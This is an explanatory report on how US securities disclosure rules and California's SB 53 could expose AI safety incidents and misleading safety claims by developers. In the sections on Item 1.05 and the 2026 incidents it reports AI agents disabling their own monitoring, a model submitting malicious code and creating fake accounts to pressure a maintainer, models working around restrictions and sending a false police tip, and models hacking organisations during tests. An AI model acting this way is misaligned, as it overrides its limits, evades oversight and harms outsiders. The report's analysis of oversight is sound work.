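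The reports could be much more valuable to a regulator or a court. A developer must tell California the date of an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so the report's arrival date shows roughly when the developer found out. Comparing those two dates with the date of a financial filing can show whether the filing called a risk hypothetical after the developer knew it had happened. SB 53 allows California to pass the reports to the federal government, so the SEC could compare them with a developer's filings. The SEC gained similar access to EPA's non-public system in 2005.

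For now, the records that name developers come mostly from journalists. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, links incidents to the companies involved but relies largely on press reports. It can save readers time, but it rarely includes incidents that developers have kept quiet.

A confidential register could leave the public with less information than before. The business school Maryland Smith (2025) describes a study of more than 60,000 earnings calls by 2,811 US-listed companies between 2002 and 2019. After the EPA scrutinised a company, the quantity and quality of its voluntary environmental disclosures fell by an average of 18%. AI developers might react differently, since some of them use openness about risk to attract customers and staff. But if they did become more guarded, the public would lose some voluntary disclosures and still be unable to see the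 official reports.

### How far the comparison with polluted land holds

An inspector can sample contaminated soil forty years after the dumping, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. An AI model is harder to check later, because its developer can change or withdraw it within weeks, and the logs of what it did are on the developer's or its customers' computers. But if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a copy can keep testing it for years. DeepSeek has released the weights of many of its models, so outsiders can examine them more closely than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. However, DeepSeek files nothing with the SEC, so there is no annual report to compare the results with.

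Investigators can measure some of the harm from AI by counting the computers that an AI agent broke into, the files it deleted or the money it helped to steal. Determining how much of the harm the model caused is harder, because a criminal who used a chatbot to plan an attack might have managed without it, perhaps a few weeks later. Pollution cases raise a similar difficulty, since nobody can say whose solvent reached a particular well. Superfund largely avoids the question by allowing the government to collect the full cleanup cost from any one of the polluters.

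The comparison is weakest here because no US law does this for AI. An EPA letter affects a company's accounts because the company already knows that the law will probably make it pay. A letter from California's Office of Emergency Services about a safety incident would have no such effect. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not make developers pay for the damage their models cause, so victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

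The EU has gone somewhat further. Under a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, the makers of defective software, including AI, are liable to injured people even if they were careful. The directive covers only products put on the market after that date, whereas Superfund liability is retroactive, which brought decades of old dumping into companies' accounts. The directive also requires the victim to show a defect, which the government does not have to do at a Superfund site.

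Item 103's fixed disclosure threshold for environmental penalties has no equivalent for AI either. SpaceX would have to tell investors if a regulator sought a $400,000 penalty from it for polluting the air around its data centre in Memphis, unless it had chosen a higher threshold. But it could leave out a case as immaterial even if California sought $1 million from it for concealing a safety incident.

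## Following safety incidents through the cybersecurity rules

Since 18 December 2023, listed companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents to investors quickly, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Such incidents could involve an AI model. Item 106 of Regulation S-K also requires companies to describe each year how they manage the risk of these incidents. The SEC wrote both rules with hackers and stolen customer data in mind, so anyone following an AI developer has to work out which safety incidents they cover.

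### What Item 1.05 requires

A company must file a report within four business days of judging that an incident is material. The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and any material impact it has had or is reasonably likely to have on the company. When adopting the rule, the SEC (2023) explained that this impact can include damage to a company's reputation or customer relationships and the prospect of lawsuits or investigations. If the company doesn't yet know some of the required facts, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of learning them.

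The SEC first proposed that companies also report whether the incident was ongoing, whether anyone had taken data, and how far repairs had progressed. It dropped this requirement after companies objected that it would help attackers. It also added an instruction allowing companies to omit technical details that would hinder their response. A developer could therefore report the theft of a model without describing the weakness the thieves used or saying whether it had been fixed.

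The US Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 final days if the risk to national security continues, for a total of up to 120. The SEC can allow further delay by special order.

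The theft of a leading AI model is an obvious candidate for such a delay, because the government might want to trace the thieves before they know anyone has noticed. The case for delaying disclosure to investors is stronger for more dangerous models.

### When the clock starts

The four-day deadline runs from when the company judges the incident material, not from when it discovers the incident. The SEC chose this starting point because companies seldom know on the first day how serious an incident is. A deadline that ran from discovery would produce more false alarms, while a company that has finished its analysis should already have most of the facts it needs for the filing. The SEC also refused to let companies wait until they had contained an attack, because investors would be trading without the news in the meantime.

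A company could otherwise avoid this deadline by never reaching a judgement, so the rule requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing the meeting of the board committee that has to decide, or rewriting internal procedures to allow more time. It also said that a company doesn't need to know the full extent of an incident before deciding. If intruders have reached what the company considers its "crown jewels", it may already know enough to decide. An AI developer would find it hard to argue that the weights of its best model don't fit that description.

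Even a company that follows the rule can take months to disclose a theft. Suppose thieves copy a model on 1 March 2027 and the developer finds out on 10 April. It investigates for about seven weeks and decides on Tuesday 1 June that the theft is material. Its 8-K is due on Monday 7 June, 58 days after the discovery and 98 days after the theft. If the Attorney General then delayed disclosure for the full 120 days, investors would learn of the theft on 5 October.

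An outsider would have trouble telling whether those seven weeks were reasonable. The rule requires the company to describe the incident's timing, but doesn't specifically require the date it judged the incident material. The penalty for filing late is also limited. The SEC can still act, but investors generally can't sue under Rule 10b-5 just because a company failed to file under Item 1.05. The SEC gives this protection where managers have to judge materiality quickly.

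### The yearly account of risk management

Item 106 requires a company to describe in its annual report its processes for "assessing, identifying, and managing" material cybersecurity risks, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them. According to eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, an online copy of the federal rules, the company should cover whether it uses outside assessors or auditors and whether it has a process for overseeing risks from its suppliers. It must also describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risks, which managers are responsible for them, and what relevant expertise those managers have. If past incidents have materially affected the company, it must explain how.

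A company can meet all these requirements without publishing any test results, naming its outside assessors, or describing what they found. The SEC considered requiring numerical measures of risk but decided against it, because nobody had suggested one that would suit every company. It also dropped a proposal that companies disclose how often their boards discussed cybersecurity.

Item 106 covers the security of an AI developer's models but not much else about their safety. The rule defines a cybersecurity threat as something that could harm the company's own systems or the information in them. A developer would have to describe how it protects its model weights from theft, but not how it checks that a model follows instructions or refuses to help with weapons.

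Anthropic has not yet published its first Item 106 disclosure, which is due with its first 10-K. An SEC advisory committee had recommended requiring the disclosure in registration statements too, arguing that companies about to go public may face greater cybersecurity risks, but the SEC declined in order to reduce the burden on companies. Once the disclosure is published, readers can compare it with the security measures in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A sentence such as "an outside firm tested the systems that store our weights in 2026" would give them a factual claim to check instead of a plan.

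They may not find many sentences like that. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five banking associations complain that companies' Item 106 disclosures have become very similar, describing much the same committees, reporting lines and frameworks. They think companies copy one another and may even be changing their procedures to match the rule. The associations want the SEC to abolish Item 106, so they have a reason to call it useless, but their complaint fits what researchers have found about risk factors.

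### What companies have filed

Companies seldom report incidents under Item 1.05. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), which summarises figures from the law firm Debevoise, reports that 26 companies had done so by 11 February 2025. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), using a later edition of the same count, gives a total of 29 by May 2026. Only three more of the several thousand companies listed in the United States had used the item in those fifteen months.

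This doesn't mean that attacks had almost stopped. Some of the first companies to file had reported incidents that they didn't consider material or hadn't finished assessing. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, advised companies to report such incidents under another heading, usually Item 8.01, which is for any event a company thinks investors would want to know about. He worried that investors would otherwise confuse minor incidents with serious ones. A company that has decided an incident is material but doesn't know its full impact should still use Item 1.05 and amend the filing later, as Debevoise (2025) explains.

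Companies took the advice, and by May 2026, 50 had reported incidents under Item 8.01. They never went on to judge most of those incidents material. The incidents may have been minor, but a company that has already disclosed an incident also has less reason to go back and declare it material.

A reader who follows an AI developer therefore has to check both headings. Companies must tag their Item 1.05 disclosures in a machine-readable format, so software can collect them automatically. They don't have to tag incidents reported under Item 8.01, so the reader has to search the text for those. Reporting under Item 8.01 is also voluntary and has no deadline, so the reader can infer almost nothing from the lack of a filing there.

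Initial filings have not been a good source of dollar amounts. Debevoise (2024) found that the first 11 companies to use Item 1.05 disclosed their incidents before they could analyse the financial effects, although the SEC had expected most companies to include that analysis. Some early filings described incidents that did not seem financially material, according to Hunton's *An Update on the SEC's Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*. Later amendments and quarterly accounts are usually better sources for what an incident cost.

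Some evidence suggests that the descriptions have improved. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) covers 41 companies that disclosed incidents from April 2024, 15 of them under Item 1.05. The law firm found that recent filings, particularly those under Item 1.05, gave more detail about the affected systems and data. This may be partly because companies responded to Gerding's advice by moving their vaguer early warnings to Item 8.01, which left the incidents they understood best under Item 1.05.

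Share prices could show whether investors learn anything from the filings. The SEC argued in 2023 that late reporting leaves shares mispriced, and that hackers and employees can profit by trading before the news comes out. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) studies how investors respond to Item 1.05 filings, but there are very few cases. If a typical share moves by about 3% on an ordinary day, the average of 29 such moves has a standard error of about 0.6% (3% divided by the square root of 29), so an average fall of less than about 1.1% would be hard to distinguish from chance. One very large breach could also account for most of the average, which would make the result weak evidence of how investors would react to the first theft of a frontier model.

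### Settlements over minimised breaches

The SEC can also act against a company that reports a breach but makes it sound smaller than it was. On 22 October 2024 it announced settlements with four technology companies over how they had described breaches by the SolarWinds attackers. The companies had made those statements before the 2023 rules took effect, so the SEC relied on the older duty not to mislead investors. None of the companies admitted or denied the findings.

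| Company | What it told investors | What it left out, according to the SEC | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unisys | Cybersecurity incidents were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had already happened, and the attackers had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | An intruder had read a limited number of its emails | The intruder had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
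| Check Point | It faced intrusions and risks, which it described in generic terms | It knew that attackers had broken in | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Attackers had broken in | What kind of code they had taken, and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed | $990,000 |

Like Alphabet and Facebook, Unisys warned that something might happen when it already had. Avaya and Mimecast did disclose their breaches, so their cases are closer to what an AI developer might face. If a developer reported that thieves had taken "some internal files" when it knew the files included the weights of its best model, the statement would be literally true. But by the SEC's reasoning it would mislead investors, because they would think the company had lost much less.

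Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They thought the SEC was using hindsight to punish companies for leaving out details that did not matter to investors. In a passage that SIFMA quotes, they wrote that the SEC should treat such companies as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one". The SEC has since dropped its case against SolarWinds, so it may be less willing to bring a similar case today. Even the $4 million penalty that Unisys paid would be trivial to any large AI developer, and the risk of shareholder lawsuits is probably a greater deterrent.

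### Whether the rules will survive

The same five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish Item 1.05, and in April 2026 they asked it to abolish Item 106 too. They argue that a public filing during an attack alerts other criminals and takes staff away from the response. Ransomware gangs have pressured victims to pay by threatening to report them to the SEC. Financial companies must already file at least ten kinds of confidential cyber incident reports with federal agencies, and the associations think these reports are a better way to organise a defence.

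They also point to the move from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 as proof that companies will disclose incidents without a special rule. This argument is weak because the SEC had told companies to report immaterial incidents under Item 8.01. The move doesn't show that a company would report a material incident as quickly without a deadline. If the SEC abolished Item 1.05, a developer that lost its weights might not have to tell investors until its next quarterly report. The wait could be longer if half-yearly reporting also became an option.

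The banks were still pressing their case in June 2026, according to *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had opened a review of all of Regulation S-K that January, but by early December there was no sign that the SEC had formally proposed repealing either rule. The disclosure changes it proposed in November concerned executives' pay, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.

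### Four kinds of AI incident

Item 1.05 covers an AI incident only if it meets the rule's definition of a cybersecurity incident. The definition requires an unauthorised event, or a series of related ones, that occurs on or through the company's information systems and endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. "Information systems" includes systems the company uses but doesn't own. The table applies this definition to four cases. The answers are judgements, since no court seems to have applied the rule to an AI model's behaviour.

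| Event | Does it endanger the developer's own systems or information? | Would the developer have to file under Item 1.05? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Yes | Yes, if the theft is material |
| A customer uses a model to attack someone else | Usually not | No |
| A model acts outside its instructions on the developer's systems | Often | Only if the result is material, which will be rare |
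| A model acts outside its instructions on other people's systems | Usually not | No, even if the harm is serious |

The theft of weights is the clearest case. The developer still has its copy, but the weights are no longer confidential. The SEC noted that when other intellectual property is stolen, a company may suffer no immediate harm but can predict harm once the thieves sell what they took, so it can judge the theft material straight away. But the theft of an outdated model that earns little money might not be material to investors, even if criminals could do a great deal of damage with it.

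The rules apply no matter whose computers the thieves broke into. If they took Anthropic's weights from a data centre that it rents from SpaceX, each company would have to decide whether the theft was material to itself. The SEC says that both companies may have to report, or only one, or neither. A customer can rely on what its supplier normally tells it and generally doesn't have to make further enquiries, so a supplier that is slow to tell the developer about an incident could delay the developer's filing.

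A rival might instead copy a model by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. The developer could lose much of the commercial value of its model even though no one had accessed the weights. It might argue that this was a breach of its terms of use, not a cybersecurity incident.

When criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, the attack may run through the developer's systems, but those systems are working normally and the attack endangers the hospital's information. If a listed company owned the hospital, that company might have to file, but the rule wouldn't require it to name the model, and it might not know that the attackers had used one. The developer itself might have to file if a customer tricked the model into revealing other customers' conversations, because the developer would then have failed to keep information in its own systems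 confidential.

The SEC considers accidents "unauthorized" too, such as a company exposing customer data by mistake, so a cybersecurity incident doesn't need a human attacker. An AI agent that deleted its developer's files or switched off a security tool could therefore cause one. An employee who uses a valid password to delete the company's records has done something the company didn't authorise, and the same reasoning could apply to the agent, even if the developer argues that it had given the agent access to the system. The SEC also wants companies to read the definition broadly.

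Such an event has apparently already happened at OpenAI, whose AI agents disabled their own monitoring, according to an ABC News headline. OpenAI is still private, so it doesn't have to file anything. A listed developer probably wouldn't have to file either if it noticed in time and lost no money or data. Investors may see an agent turning off its own monitoring as a minor problem that an engineer can fix quickly, even though it is among the most important events a developer could report to people worried about losing control of AI.

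Item 1.05 is least suited to incidents in which a model harms other people's systems. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's server, the attack runs through the developer's computers, but the information in danger belongs to someone else. The server's owner may have to report the break-in if the owner is a listed company and the damage is material to it. Item 1.05 does not require the developer to report the break-in, even if it leads to a large lawsuit. The developer could report it voluntarily under Item 8.01, and would have to consider the event when preparing the risk factors and the note on loss contingencies in its next periodic report.

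### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says that no harm resulted.

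Anthropic reported other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during the company's own tests and everyday internal work. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One case was the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which the police website marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

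Anthropic was not yet a listed company, so none of these events would have required an 8-K from it, but the result would probably be the same today. The malicious code endangered a software project and its users, and the false tip wasted police time. Neither seems to have endangered Anthropic's own systems or information, and neither cost it much money. If the project had accepted the code and passed it on to its users, some of them might have had to report an incident, perhaps without knowing that an AI model had written the code.

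Risk factors in the prospectus, however, can mislead investors whether or not an event counts as a cybersecurity incident. The dates needed to assess Anthropic's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" are public. A model sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic knew about the tip by 9 October at the latest and filed the warning on 26 October.

Whether the warning was misleading is debatable. Anthropic could argue that a tip in a spam folder is not harmful action at scale, and that its report from earlier in the month was public. Investors could answer that the main danger was a model acting on its own against outsiders, which had already happened. Anthropic largely fixed the problem on 10 November by adding real incidents to the risk factors.

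Press coverage of that amendment describes the break-ins by four models during a third party's tests. These seem to be separate from both the institute's test and the false tip. Some people probably knew about the break-ins already, since in late October ABC News was linking its article on the prospectus to a story about Anthropic's models hacking three organisations on their own during tests. The coverage doesn't establish whether the prospectus mentions the tip or the institute's test. Readers can check by searching the final version for "Philadelphia", "police" and "AI Security Institute", and by looking for a more general description that would fit either event.

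The best public accounts of these incidents came from Anthropic's voluntary report, the institute and the police. Someone following a developer's safety claims should look for such accounts first, then use the filings to see what the company told investors and when.

### Why near misses go unreported

Most of the 2026 incidents were near misses, in which a model did something alarming and little harm followed. Item 1.05 leaves out nearly all such events because a company has to report an incident only if it is material to investors, and a failed attack on its systems rarely is.

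The SEC's 2022 proposal would have required companies to disclose incidents that were immaterial separately but had become material together. Companies replied that they had too many minor incidents to track, and the SEC dropped the requirement. It instead added "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" to its definition of an incident. Several attacks by the same group can therefore count as one incident, and so can attacks by different groups that exploit the same weakness.

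That wording might suit AI models fairly well, since every copy of a model has the same flaws. If 30 copies of an agent each damaged a few of the developer's files because of one fault in training, the developer would have good reason to assess the damage as a whole. But the total damage would still have to be material, which it would not be if all 30 failures were harmless.

Near misses happen more often than disasters and can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Suppose one in 100 serious unauthorised actions by a company's AI agents causes a material loss on the company's own systems. If the actions are independent, there is about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that 50 of them would lead to no filing under Item 1.05. Investors then couldn't tell from these filings whether the company's agents had ever misbehaved, even though the company would know it had a problem.

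The banks want to narrow the definition further. SIFMA suggests that if the SEC keeps Item 106, it should cover only incidents that cause actual harm and a serious disruption, and only on systems the company controls. It also wants to remove the wording about related incidents, because it is unclear how similar or close together the events must be. The SEC rejected the first of these ideas in 2023, saying that harm can follow long after an incident. If the SEC now adopted the narrower definition and applied it to Item 1.05 as well, a developer could argue that it had nothing to report when thieves copied its weights from a rented data centre but had not yet used them.

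## What can be done when a filing and a safety claim disagree

In January 2026, after an international outcry over sexualised pictures made with its chatbot Grok, xAI announced that it had added blocks against them. That spring, xAI's owner, SpaceX, wrote in its draft registration statement that it faced allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images of others without their consent, as well as sexualised content representing children, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX warned that it could lose access to certain markets because of the resulting inquiries, "which has occurred in the past".

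Both statements can be true, since the allegations may concern images made before the blocks. To show a contradiction, a critic would need evidence that the blocks were failing when SpaceX sold its shares in June. Suppose SpaceX had written in its final prospectus that it "has blocked Grok from making such images", although xAI staff had got past the blocks in 30 of 100 attempts in an internal test in March. The sentence and the test are invented to illustrate how such a mismatch could be pursued through the routes that US securities law provides. SEC staff can question a company within weeks. An SEC enforcement case usually takes more than a year, and a shareholder lawsuit often takes longer. How soon an employee's tip has an effect depends on how quickly someone else acts on it.

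### Questions from SEC staff

The staff who review filings can act soonest because they don't have to prove anything. They send the company a letter of numbered questions, called comments, and the company answers in writing and revises its draft. The exchange continues until the staff have no more questions.

The SEC staff's power comes from timing. By law, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing unless the company postpones it. Companies nearly always do, and Anthropic included the standard wording on the cover of its S-1. The SEC then decides when the sale can begin, so a company that wants to sell soon has good reason to answer the staff.

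*Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026) reports that SpaceX submitted its draft filing on 30 March 2026 and received 56 comments from SEC staff on 24 April. Three more rounds of comments followed before the company listed on 12 June. In a recent sample of 50 companies going public, the first letter contained 22 comments on average and 45 at most. But SpaceX is unusually complicated, and the staff have sent longer letters to other companies, such as Alibaba, which received 86 comments in 2014.

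The SEC published the SpaceX letters on 13 July, a month after the shares began trading. Its staff had repeatedly asked why the company did not report its monthly active users. McKenna and Usvyatsky also mention comments on tax, revenue, shareholders' rights, the useful lives of equipment, the risk factors and the level of detail about the AI segment. None of these subjects is specifically about Grok's safety, although the comments on risk factors could have touched on it. Anyone can check by searching the letters for "Grok" and "safety".

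If the SEC takes as long as it did with SpaceX, Anthropic's letters will be released around 20 December, but those of Figma, a design software company, took eight weeks in 2025. OpenAI's letters are still confidential. SEC staff do not seem to have challenged a developer's safety claim in any letter made public so far.

Before the letters are released, readers can guess what the staff asked by looking at what changed between a company's confidential draft and its public S-1. McKenna and Usvyatsky did this for SpaceX in May. The letters later confirmed several of their guesses, but some comments had led to no change in the text, so the comparison could not reveal them.

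Outsiders can also write to SEC staff during a review. SOC Investment Group, which criticised how SpaceX had accounted for xAI, planned to check whether the staff's published letters asked about the same point, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The timing of a letter also matters. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the offering in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released on 10 June, two days before SpaceX listed.

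In the Grok example, the staff could ask SpaceX what evidence it had for its claim that it had blocked the images. SpaceX would then have to describe the March test, weaken the claim, or commit a crime by misleading a federal agency. But the staff would need a reason to ask, since they don't test products themselves.

Once a company is listed, SEC staff must review its filings at least once every three years. Larger established companies must also disclose in their annual reports any staff comments left unresolved for more than about six months. The disclosure requirement doesn't yet apply to SpaceX or Anthropic, because both count as non-accelerated filers.

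### SEC enforcement and exaggerated AI claims

The SEC's enforcement lawyers can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, so they could obtain the March test. They would have to prove that the sentence was false or misleading, and that it was material. Because SpaceX was selling shares, they could use a part of the Securities Act that requires them to prove only negligence, meaning that the people who wrote the sentence should have checked the test results but didn't. The SEC doesn't have to show that any investor lost money.

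It has used these powers several times against companies that exaggerated their AI. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by an economic consultancy, dates the first of these "AI washing" cases to 2024. The table includes two shareholder suits for comparison.

| Company | What it claimed | What it allegedly did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia, investment adviser (SEC, March 2024) | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty |
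| Global Predictions, investment adviser (SEC, March 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, restaurant technology (SEC, January 2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without staff | It first used another company's software, and later needed people for most orders | Order to stop, with no fine |
| Nate, shopping app (SEC and prosecutors, April 2025) | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | Charges against the founder, who had raised over $42 million |
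| iLearningEngines, training software (shareholders, 2024) | It had strong AI credentials | It misled investors about them | Bankruptcy in December 2024; prosecutors indicted two executives in April 2026 |
| Richtech Robotics (shareholders, February 2026) | It had a partnership with Microsoft | Microsoft denied it | Shareholders sued within four days |

The allegations in all six cases concern a company's technology or commercial success. Most of the facts were easy to check once someone looked inside the company. An investigator could count the workers at Nate, and Microsoft knew whether the claimed partnership existed. A safety claim is usually about something a model won't do, so an investigator needs a failure or a test result to disprove it.

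Fines of this size would not worry a large AI developer. Enforcement is also slow. The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025 over statements the company made between 2021 and 2023. Unisys and the three other companies that minimised the SolarWinds breach settled almost four years after the attack became public.

### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5

Shareholders can often sue sooner than the SEC, but winning takes them much longer. Which law they use matters a great deal.

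| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | The registration statement when it took effect | Any public statement connected with buying or selling shares |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company | The speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless |
| Who can sue | Buyers whose shares came from that offering | Anyone who bought or sold at a price the falsehood affected |
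| Cause of the loss | The company must prove that something else caused it | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused it |
| Latest date | Three years after the offering | Five years after the violation |

Shareholders could challenge the invented sentence about Grok more easily under Section 11 than under Rule 10b-5. Section 11 would require them to show only that the blocks did not work as described and that a reasonable investor would have cared. Under Rule 10b-5, they would also need facts strongly suggesting that someone responsible for the sentence knew about the March test or recklessly ignored it. They would need those facts when they sued, because a 1995 law bars them from demanding internal documents until a judge has let the case proceed.

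Section 11 has limits too, because damages under Section 11 exclude whatever a buyer paid above the offering price. Suppose a company sells shares at $100, they rise to $150, and then they fall to $120 when the truth comes out. Someone who bought at $150 may have lost $30 because of the falsehood but can recover nothing under Section 11. If the shares fell to $70 instead, that buyer and someone who had paid $100 could each claim up to $30. A developer whose shares have risen sharply since it went public therefore faces little danger under Section 11, even if its prospectus was very inaccurate.

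Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. This becomes hard once employees and early investors start selling older shares on the same exchange.

### Who is responsible for the text

A company's top executives and most of its directors sign the registration statement, which makes them liable under Section 11 along with the company. They can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reason to believe the text, a defense the company doesn't have.

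The chief executive and chief financial officer also personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood, and they vouch for the procedures that bring important information to the people writing it. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. Anthropic's executives will first have to sign one with the company's first 10-K. If its safety team had found a serious problem and never told the people writing the report, the executives might honestly believe the text, but the SEC could still ask whether the reporting procedures worked.

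Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are also liable under Section 11, so before an offering they interview managers, read contracts and collect letters from lawyers and accountants. This due diligence should include the filing's statements about safety, because the banks can't rely on an auditor for them. A careful bank would ask an AI developer for its unredacted risk reports and the outside reviews of them. But banks keep the results private, and they earn their fee only if the sale goes ahead.

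Auditors check a company's accounts, but they read the rest of its annual report only for conflicts with those accounts and don't test whether it is true. They have no agreed standard for judging a claim that a model will not help build a weapon, and most would not know how to test it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, an auditor is liable only for the parts of a registration statement it certified.

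The same provision could apply to an evaluator such as METR if it agreed to be named in a prospectus as having prepared a safety report. Investors could then hold an outside expert liable for errors, but few evaluators could bear that risk.

### Suits over AI, and the one closest to safety

CRA counted 87 shareholder class actions filed between 2021 and March 2026 over statements about AI. Class actions let many investors with the same complaint sue together. The count rose from 9 in 2023 to 23 in 2024, then was 21 in 2025. Investors invoked Section 11 in 22 of the 87 suits, more often than in other securities cases, and usually together with Rule 10b-5.

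CRA sorted the allegations into overlapping categories, none of which is for safety. The largest, with 67 suits, was about demand for AI products or the company's ability to make money from them. Exaggerated abilities came up in 37 suits, undisclosed limits or failures in 25, and inadequate risk warnings in 24.

The best-known defendants fit this pattern. GigaLaw's *Shareholders Sue Apple for Overstating Progress on AI Features* reports that investors sued Apple in June 2025 for playing down how long it would need to add advanced AI to its voice assistant Siri. Oracle's investors sued in February 2026 after worries about its spending on data centres. In June 2026, Microsoft's investors accused it of overstating its success with AI and hiding its difficulties, according to The D&O Diary.

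The closest thing to a lawsuit over an AI safety claim involves self-driving cars. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to report to regulators what actually happened. The public learned of the dragging only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued that December, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan let their main claims go ahead. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) explain in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that the judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulators' record. The differences were enough for investors to allege both that the statements were false and that Cruise knew it.

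The judge also ruled on how Cruise described its technology. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless", which a reasonable investor would take to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. They had also said the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term defined in an engineering standard. Investors could sue over the "Level 4" claim because the judge could check it against that definition. If a developer announced that it had had no "critical safety incidents", a court might similarly check the claim against the definition of that term in California's SB 53.

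Cruise had to file its reports after a visible accident on a public street. If a model misbehaves on its developer's computers, there may be no record outside the company. New state laws may create more records. Under a Connecticut law that Pao and colleagues describe, large developers must give their directors and officers quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. If such a summary reached a court, an executive who had received it would have trouble denying knowledge of the danger. So far, no SEC case or shareholder suit seems to concern a safety claim by a developer of large general-purpose models.

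### SpaceX's ban on class actions

SpaceX's bylaws would be an extra obstacle for a shareholder misled about Grok. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, analyses them in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). The bylaws direct Section 11 claims to a Texas business court. Rule 10b-5 claims would go to private arbitration because that court has no power to hear them. Shareholders can't bring a class action in either place, or against the underwriters.

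Someone who lost $30 on each of 100 shares would have to spend far more than $3,000 on lawyers to recover the money. A pension fund that lost the same amount on each of a million shares would be out $30 million and might sue alone. Class actions matter because they return much more money to investors than the SEC does. In 2024, settlements paid investors $3.7 billion, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement, according to Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. Labaton is a law firm that represents shareholders, so it has a stake in the argument.

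Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf, for example for ignoring a known danger. At SpaceX they need to own 3% of the company to do so, which would be about $53 billion at the $1.77 trillion valuation in its offering.

SEC staff had twice refused to let an offering proceed because the company required arbitration, according to Fenwick's *SEC Weighs in on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*, but in September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to stop treating such clauses as an obstacle to an offering. The courts have not decided whether SpaceX's clauses are valid. Manesh thinks the ban on class actions is more vulnerable for Section 11 claims, because federal arbitration law does not protect the ban in those cases.

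Anthropic could not easily copy the arrangement. It is a Delaware company, and Delaware bars companies from forcing shareholders to arbitrate internal corporate claims. A clause that chooses where shareholders can sue must include a Delaware court (Simpson Thacher, 2025). But a company might persuade a court that federal arbitration law overrides Delaware's ban, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026).

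### Employees and the OpenAI complaint

In the Grok example, xAI's own staff would be the most likely to know about the March test. Any of them could report it to the SEC, anonymously if they used a lawyer. They would not need to prove fraud, but they would have to connect the test to a possible breach of securities law. The failed blocks alone would not be enough, so they would have to show that SpaceX told investors something different.

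If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A tip that led to the $4 million Unisys penalty would have earned $400,000 to $1.2 million. The penalties against Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto were too small for any award. A senior AI researcher may hold shares worth many times the likely award, so the awards may appeal more to people who have already decided to speak.

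Companies can discourage whistleblowers in other ways. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

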